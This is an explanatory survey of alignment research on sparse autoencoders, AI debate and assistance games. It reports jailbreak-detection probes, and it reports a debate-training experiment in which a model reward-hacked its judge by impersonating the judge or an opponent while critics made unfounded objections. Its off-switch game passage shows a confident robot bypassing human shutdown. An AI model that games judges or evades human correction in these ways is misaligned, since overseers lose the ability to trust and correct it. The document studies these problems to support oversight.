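Here x is the network's activity, c is the list of feature strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each row of M is the direction of one feature, b shifts the strengths up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

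Suppose training has already found the three directions in the table and b is zero. For each feature, the encoder multiplies the activity by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds the results. The activity (2, 0) gives 2 for Korean text and −1 for each of the others, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the Korean direction by 2 and recovers (2, 0) exactly.

The same encoder makes mistakes when features are active together. If Korean text and web requests both had a strength of 2, the activity would be (1, 1.73), and the encoder would give each a strength of only 1. The method therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning few are active at once.

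In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance. Training finds them by adjusting M and b to reduce a loss:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty weighted by α. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reconstruct the activity from many features, and none of them would have to mean anything to a person.

As a side effect, the penalty makes training favour strengths that are slightly too low. If α is 0.4, the exact reconstruction of (2, 0) has a loss of 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. If b reduces the strength of the Korean feature to 1.8, the error is 0.2² = 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, so the loss falls to 0.76. Several later designs tried to correct this underestimation.

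Training needs no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active, writes a description of the feature, and uses the description to predict how strongly the feature is active in other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual strengths is the feature's interpretability score. In one dictionary, a feature for the letter W scored 0.55 and one for legal terms scored 0.19.

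### Adoption in 2023 and 2024

Cunningham and colleagues published their study of two small Pythia language models in September 2023. The features they extracted scored higher for interpretability than individual neurons or directions found by older statistical methods, although the advantage almost disappeared in the final layer. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, published a much more detailed study of a one-layer model on 4 October. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the model's activity and found that more data made the features sharper and easier to interpret.

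The two groups had influenced each other. Bricken and colleagues noted that outside researchers had investigated sparse autoencoders in response to Anthropic's earlier paper on superposition. They also described their own method as similar to the one in Conjecture's report. By May 2024 Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of the September paper, was a co-author of Anthropic's next major study, so Anthropic's later work is not independent of the outside team.

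*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers reported features that responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, and it talked about the bridge constantly.

OpenAI published a variant called TopK in June 2024, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. DeepMind published two other designs that year, then released Gemma Scope, a large collection of trained autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. EleutherAI had been involved from the start, as three researchers affiliated with it co-wrote the September 2023 paper. In 2024 its researchers developed the automated labelling procedure further and applied it to millions of features.

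| Date | Work | Model | Features in a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million and 410 million parameters | Twice the number of dimensions in the main comparison |
| October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| May 2024 | Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Up to 34 million |
| August 2024 | DeepMind's Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, including the 9-billion-parameter version | About 16,000 to 1 million for that version |

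### Why the method was easy to copy

The three formulas above contain the basic recipe. Cunningham and colleagues published their code, and training their autoencoders took far less compute than training the language model. Bricken and colleagues added an appendix of practical advice, including how to handle features that stop activating during training. A student could therefore repeat the work on a small model without help from either team.

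Training autoencoders for large models took more compute, which made released weights important. Gemma Scope let researchers study a 9-billion-parameter model without first training an autoencoder for it. Much of the later work criticizing the method also used these weights.

The method also gave researchers numbers to improve. They could demonstrate progress with a new design that had lower reconstruction error for the same number of active features, without showing that the features were useful for anything. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. They compared the designs on a practical task and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

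Bricken and colleagues had warned about this problem from the start. They looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none satisfactory. Interpretability scores have a similar weakness. When later researchers applied the method to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, the scores in several settings were close to those for trained models.

Personal influence may also have mattered. The blogger agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, credits much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda's charisma and the many young researchers he mentored. This is one participant's impression, but Nanda supervised several of the projects that improved or tested the method.

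### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test on a practical task. The task was to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, even if the request included a jailbreak (text meant to get around the model's safeguards).

The researchers compared two kinds of classifier on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. One was an ordinary linear probe that used all of the model's activity at one layer, and the other used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

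The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that the classifiers had never seen. The researchers also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters, so a classifier could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where the score is the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data well. Classifiers with about 20 features fit it and worked on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

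Gemma Scope's autoencoders had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, so the team tuned them on chat data. This closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, by 0.048 on the unfamiliar examples before tuning and 0.039 afterwards. The reconstruction had evidently lost some of the relevant information.

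The experiment favoured the linear probe in one respect, because the team had already used autoencoder features to find and correct flaws in the training data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless examples. Without these corrections, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

### Tests on other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding sparse autoencoders would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. They used 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to recognising ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose the autoencoder for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders also gave no overall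 advantage when training data were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

The result depended heavily on the quality of the comparison. Autoencoder classifiers that used only the last token of a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of tasks. Those that used the whole text won on 19.6%, but the standard methods were still using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave the standard methods the whole text as well, the autoencoders won on 8.7%.

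Some features were also narrower than they looked. One that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. Its description mentioned living rooms but gave no sign that the feature worked only in English.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both studies, so the two are not independent. But neither researcher had an obvious motive to discredit the method, because both had spent much of the previous year developing it. A separate team reached a similar conclusion about steering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity to make it write about a chosen concept.

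*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing steering methods. An AI judge rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, while one that omits the concept scores 0.

| Method | Steering (maximum 2) | Detecting a concept (maximum 1) |
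|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | – |

The difference-in-means method takes a model's average activity on texts that include a concept and subtracts its average on texts that do not. It is much simpler than a sparse autoencoder but requires labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder finds features without them. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to inaccurate automatic feature labels. If a feature is mislabelled, turning it up will produce the wrong concept even when the feature itself works.

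### A later defence on steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for better labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their own posts, and searched Gemma Scope for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and inactive on others. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several of the websites, the scores were close to those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, though prompting still did better.

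This is good evidence that bad labels had hidden some of what the features could do, but weaker evidence that autoencoders beat simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that the autoencoder already represented well. They took the LoRA and difference-in-means scores from the earlier experiment, which had used other concepts. Their new labels also improved prompting, perhaps because the labels were simpler. But they pointed out that the gap between steering and prompting had mostly closed on the part of the score that measures the concept, which simpler labels alone would not explain.

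The procedure also required labelled data to choose features, which removed one of the method's main attractions. With those labels, a researcher could use difference in means and skip the autoencoder. A comparison in 2026 still favoured the simpler method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for controlling which language a model writes in. Difference in means scored 84.5 when applied to the model's original activity and 42.3 when applied to autoencoder features. The two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

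### Exploration, debugging and the charge of overcorrection

Other defenders argued that the critics had tested the wrong thing. Sam Marks, who had co-written research on circuits made of autoencoder features, thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a classifier handle unfamiliar data. In his view, DeepMind had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. A negative result would count against many interpretability methods and reveal little about autoencoders in particular.

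Marks preferred tasks for which the right labelled data do not exist. In his example, a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies has learned to rely on gender. Researchers who cannot collect data that separate gender from profession can still find the features related to gender and remove them. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in that case, so the task had been easier than he thought.

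The DeepMind team replied that its decision did not depend on one experiment. Other groups had also reported failures, and the method had known flaws. One is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specialised feature activates instead. The team thought that if sparse autoencoders were as promising as they had once seemed, convincing successes would have been easier to produce. It agreed that the method was useful for exploring a model or dataset when researchers do not yet know what they are looking for.

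Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Many of the disputed sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. A vote among three language models suggested that about a quarter of the dataset's labels were wrong. Ordinary logistic regression could find the same errors, but existing websites for browsing autoencoder features made the search easier. The autoencoder's advantage was therefore mostly convenience, which may be reason enough to use one when a researcher has many datasets to check.

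The blogger agarriga called the new pessimism an overcorrection. Agarriga conceded that autoencoders leave about a fifth of the variation in a model's activity unexplained, and that they had not helped with the blogger's own research. But agarriga argued that they are the best attempt so far to identify the concepts a language model uses, and that researchers should keep improving them. The tests above don't rule this out, because they measured current autoencoders on tasks with known targets. It is much harder to score how well autoencoders find concepts that nobody has thought to look for.

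### A narrower role

In its March 2025 post, the DeepMind team said it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not advise everyone to stop. Nine months later, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a larger set of autoencoders covering every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release also includes transcoders, related tools that imitate what a part of the network does to its input. For the project, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

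The release is compatible with the earlier decision, because the team could still supply autoencoders to others as a tool after it stopped treating better ones as a main research goal. Google DeepMind recommended them for studying jailbreaks and auditing AI agents, which are closer to debugging than to fully explaining a model's computations. It also adopted a newer training technique meant to fix some flaws in the first Gemma Scope. Some of the work may have begun before March, so the release is imperfect evidence of the team's priorities in December.

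Academic research also continued. Lamsiyah and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg reviewed 138 studies on autoencoders in language processing. Their review cites papers from the 2026 ICLR and ACL conferences, which may reflect topics chosen much earlier, but it also cites preprints from August and September 2026, about a year and a half after DeepMind's post. Many of the studies have practical aims, such as improving search across languages or detecting false statements, and some use the features to build new systems rather than to explain an existing model.

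This is weak evidence that users shifted from companies to universities, because a review of published papers will miss much of the use inside companies. Anthropic and DeepMind both continued to build on sparse autoencoders in 2025. Academics were also not new to the method, since MIT and Stanford researchers had led two of the main critical tests.

The evidence better supports a narrower role for sparse autoencoders. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe to detect a known property, and trying simpler directions before using an autoencoder to control a model's output. They see a stronger case for autoencoders when researchers want a large, reusable vocabulary of features for exploring many questions. DeepMind approached the subject differently but holds a similar position.

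Sparse autoencoders lost support among people who had hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts, including Lee Sharkey, one of the method's originators. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons and began trying to decompose a network's weights instead of its activity. Researchers who had never worked with him were still publishing on sparse autoencoders.

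## Debate: experiments by independent groups

In their 2018 paper on debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei reported one small experiment with images and called for more. Universities, companies and small research groups have since done most of the testing, with both people and language models, and their results often conflict.

### The game and the case for honesty

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which system said the most true and useful things, and each system learns to win. The arguments are there to make sure that good answers earn the reward, so after training, developers need only the opening answers.

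In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. Alice would have lost if she had switched from Alaska to Hawaii.

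Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell, which only experiments can establish. Irving and colleagues drew intuition from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time can solve some problems alone and check proposed answers to some harder ones. The same judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE by watching a long enough debate between perfect players. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

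Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must say how many are in each half of the range, so she has to lie about at least one half. She claims three between 8 and 15, where there are two. Bob picks that half, and Alice has to split it and give a count for each part. Her false claim narrows to the numbers 12 to 15, then to 14 and 15, and finally to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. A range of 16 numbers takes four halvings, and a range of a billion would take about 30.

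The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never errs, and the paper called it an analogy. In the image experiment, a judge network identified a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The dishonest debater had to commit to a false digit at the start. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

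### Irving's moves and OpenAI's human debates

Irving, the lead author, continued working on debate when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, and then to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where he became chief scientist. His later papers on debate therefore continue his own work, even though they came from new employers. Anthropic's work on debate is also connected to an originator of the idea, because Amodei now runs the company.

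The first follow-up took place at OpenAI. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving discussed debate experiments in both social science and machine learning, and why AI safety needed social scientists. OpenAI's team held debates between people. In 2020 Beth Barnes, who worked on them, described a serious obstacle, the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines an obfuscated argument as a dishonest argument that one debater can easily produce but the other cannot efficiently refute.

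Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false, but a randomly chosen step has only a 1% chance of being the faulty one. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the debaters can always find the error.

### New York University's reading tests

Sam Bowman's group at New York University took up debate without the founders' involvement. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called his agenda a "fork" of an older series of ideas, especially the 2018 paper.

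The group used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. A debater who has read the story knows more than a judge who hasn't. Irving and colleagues had recommended using this kind of gap in place of one between an AI and a human judge, because the AI systems of 2018 were mostly too weak to have such an advantage.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to a question about a story and to pick out supporting extracts. They then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

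The arguments in that experiment did not include rebuttals, so the group added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

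*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) changed the design so that judges saw only short quotations from the story, chosen by the debaters, and could prolong the debate by asking questions. The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team. The study also introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

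The judges competed for a high score on a formula that rewarded accuracy and brevity:

Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. Stopping at 80% after one extension scores −0.32 − 0.05 = −0.37. Reaching 90% after four scores −0.15 − 0.20 = −0.35, so the three extra rounds would raise the score by only 0.02. Without the penalty for extensions, debaters could have kept quoting until they had revealed the whole story.

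There were two reasons for caution. The researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. Also, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested this was because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

### More persuasive debaters

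In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a large advantage for debate with AI debaters. They also hid the stories from judges and allowed verified quotations. To make the debaters more persuasive, they generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model predicted the judge would like most.

| Help given to the judge | AI judge correct | Human judge correct |
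|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The AI judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. This result matters more for the 2018 proposal than the averages do, because training would push systems to become persuasive. It suggests that, on these questions, persuasive skill helps the truthful side more than the other side when the two debate each other.

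That experiment selected arguments without training the debaters. Later that year, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported training debaters on QuALITY with a version of direct preference optimisation, the simplified form of learning from comparisons. The training made judges more accurate.

### When the judge can see the evidence

A supervisor of advanced AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to judge an answer. Zachary Kenton and others at DeepMind tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy, but they warned that consultancy was probably easy to beat because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. On the reading tasks, debate was not significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the article.

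*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that handicap. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. In the paper's version of consultancy, the first model defended its answer without a critic. The judge saw the problem and the answer in both cases. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages their performance at recognising correct answers and at recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

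| Task | Debater | Judge | Judge's gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

The three large gains were statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise objections without checking them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

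Five pairings are too few to establish this rule, especially since the successful ones also used the most capable models. The team's updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds a mathematics test and emphasises that the judge needs a minimum level of ability.

### Training with debate

In August 2026 DeepMind reported a test much closer to the original proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model voted eight times on whether Alice was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

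The researchers compared this with ordinary AI feedback, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution, and with training on the true answers. Accuracy on problems kept out of training peaked at 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with the true answers. The share of the gap that debate closed was therefore:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The exact share is uncertain because the peak with true answers came from a single training run. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This difference is more useful than the exact share, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training on tasks without known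 answers and would benefit from a method that doesn't deteriorate.

The researchers had hoped Bob would confirm correct solutions, and his prompt told him to. But he was rewarded when Alice lost, and he learned to quibble with almost everything. Without a word limit, he won nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though they may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argued that a dishonest Bob is acceptable as long as Alice's first answer is correct, since developers would discard the rest.

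Wells and others trained debaters in a similar way at about the same time. Their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections that the judge increasingly accepted. In longer debates, the critic approved the solution at first and condemned it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that the model used in this experiment could already solve most of the problems before training, which left debate less to improve.

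It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On 28 questions, adding a critic generally improved the chosen solutions, but selecting stronger critiques made no significant difference. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, debates with a fixed critic did no better than ordinary AI feedback, suggesting that the critic does need training. Selecting from existing outputs may miss strategies that a model would learn only over a long training run.

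### Human and AI judges

Most recent experiments use AI judges, although the 2018 proposal was about human ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known topics in technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each of the 507 human participants judged one case, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic.

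Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. When groups of people combined their verdicts in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

The contrast is less simple than the title suggests. People had much more room to improve, and even after a debate they did only slightly better than chance when choosing between two answers. The AI judges started with far more knowledge of the topics. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but it does not show that people would supervise AI systems better than AI judges would.

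### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from whether judges could see the evidence. When judges can't see the story, debaters help them partly by supplying quotations, which is easier than helping them reason about facts they already have. The first New York experiment fits this explanation, since extracts helped judges and arguments didn't. An opponent can also reveal what a lone consultant would leave out. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

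How well debate performs also depends on what it is compared with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared it with consultants assigned to the wrong answer half the time, using claims about Covid and climate. AI judges became much more accurate with consultants who were right and much less accurate with those who were wrong, while debate kept their accuracy steadier. Debate can therefore beat this kind of consultancy without clearly beating an unaided judge, as happened on DeepMind's reading tasks in 2024.

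Weak critics can explain some null results, perhaps including the 2023 result with GPT-4. Strong critics create a different problem when they can write at any length. Khan and colleagues limited each argument in a debate to 150 words because AI judges favoured longer ones, and DeepMind later needed similar limits to keep training stable. Results obtained with word limits may not hold without them.

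The experiments also measure different things. Most measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but training is supposed to improve the solver, the model that answers the question. Wells and others saw the solver improve while the judge got worse, so both supporters and critics of debate could cite the same training run.

### The theoretical line

Debate also spread through mathematics, which needed no judges or language models. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) built a formal model of debate a year after the original proposal. In much of the later theory, researchers tried to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras did so for a limited class of problems, for which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing.

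The same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate in 2025 to deal with obfuscated arguments. One debater breaks a claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The method works when small errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion. Irving and others at the UK AI Security Institute also sketched a safety case that year, a structured argument that a system is safe. Elasky and colleagues explain that the safety case relies on debate providing a trustworthy reward, and on further assumptions about how training explores and settles on strategies.

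Li and colleagues simplified the approach in October 2026. In their example, Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a statement, which counts as true if a majority do. If the statement is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so at least one-sixth of all the papers are ones she has misrepresented. Bob picks a paper at random from those she says support it, and his chance of finding a false one is at least:

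(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the statement, a single error would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. The new rules let him object that her argument is too fragile, and she loses. In a debate three levels deep, with 99 parts at each level, a full search would cover 970,299 (99³) final claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance at each level, he finds a false claim in at least one of every 64 attempts on average, and about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of finding one. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box.

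In November, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues questioned the framework itself in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). Earlier theory mostly dealt with who wins when the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas systems in training have to learn this. They found problems that cooperating debaters could learn with a fixed number of mistakes but opposing debaters could not learn at all. They also found problems that take d mistakes to learn from a perfect judge, but if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes required grows in proportion to d × k. Occasional errors by a human judge could therefore cause many more mistakes in learning.

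### What outsiders could reuse

Far fewer of these groups are independent of the founders than their variety of employers suggests:

| Work | Main institutions | Connection to the founders |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both studies | New York University | None in the listed affiliations |
| Michael and colleagues | New York University | Bowman also worked at Anthropic |
| Khan and colleagues | University College London and others | Four of ten authors worked at Anthropic |
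| Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Irving's former employer; Brown-Cohen had written with him |
| Arcadia Alignment, and Wells and others | Arcadia Alignment; MATS | Jacob Pfau, who worked on both, co-wrote the safety case with Irving |
| Elasky and colleagues | Palaestra Research | None apparent |
| Carro and colleagues | Mainly Argentine universities | None apparent |
| Li and colleagues | University of Texas at Austin, Berkeley and DeepMind | Brown-Cohen is a co-author |
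| Lechner and colleagues | Vector Institute and Canadian universities | None apparent |

The first experiments that count as independent are the two from 2022, both of which had null results. They are good evidence that debate spread, because the group put real work into the idea and continued after it failed twice. Bowman's and Brown-Cohen's connections also show that people other than Irving brought debate from one institution to another.

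A precise protocol probably helped all the experimenters. The 2018 paper listed the steps of the game, stated the claim it depended on and suggested how to imitate a gap in ability, so other researchers could run a version without asking for clarification. The rules were also simple enough to change. Irving and colleagues wanted each debater to choose what to defend, but most of the experiments up to 2024 assigned one debater a false answer.

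The QuALITY reading test made the early results easier to compare but did less to attract independent researchers. Bowman co-wrote four of the experiments that used it, and two of his co-authors worked on a fifth. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic problems instead, and Carro and colleagues wrote their own questions. Both groups adopted consultancy as a comparison, so the New York group's experimental design spread further than its dataset.

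Better language models were at least as important for the later experiments. Michael and colleagues spent about six months collecting debates with people from a university debating team. Three years later, Elasky's team of three could test debate with nine models without hiring debaters.

Commercial demand explains little of the early work, though it may matter more from now on. Companies need reliable rewards for training models on tasks without checkable answers. Li and colleagues cite a large mathematics training project from 2025 in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. A developer could adopt that technique just for its results, without being interested in how people might supervise a more capable system.

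The formal work on debate also gave complexity theorists a reason to join. They could start from a stated theorem and replace an assumption they found unrealistic, without needing computing power, human judges or a position at an AI company. Lechner and colleagues went further and asked what debaters can learn from a debate instead of who wins it.

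## Assistance games: studied in universities, little used by AI companies

Like debate, assistance games gave outside researchers a precise problem to work on. The framework mainly attracted game theorists and roboticists. University researchers have extended it since 2016, but AI companies have made little visible use of it.

### A shared goal that only the human knows

An assistance game has two players, a human and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward:

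R(s, h, a; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, h is the human's action, a is the robot's action, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities by watching the human.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to fix a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The method assumes that people do a task as well as they can, but someone who makes coffee efficiently may teach a watching robot very little. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to teach, because the robot's later success also counts as the human's.

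In one of their examples, a human makes two items before a robot takes over. The robot can make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of just one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 to the human, slightly more than the 1 from making one of each. But a robot that sees two paperclips learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total, so the human gains 3.2 from the robot's production by giving up 0.04 at the start.

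Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the environment, so the model left out the human's incentive to teach.

### When a machine lets itself be switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is the framework's best-known application. In the game, a robot considering an action can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

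Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good for the human and −10 if it is bad, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Because a human who always decides correctly would stop a bad action, waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the robot waits.

The result changes when the human makes mistakes:

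| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Wait, human wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

With these payoffs, the robot waits only if the human makes mistakes less often than the robot expects to be wrong. If the robot is 60% confident that it is right, it waits only if the human's error rate is below 40%. At 99% confidence, the error rate must be below 1%. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the human never makes mistakes.

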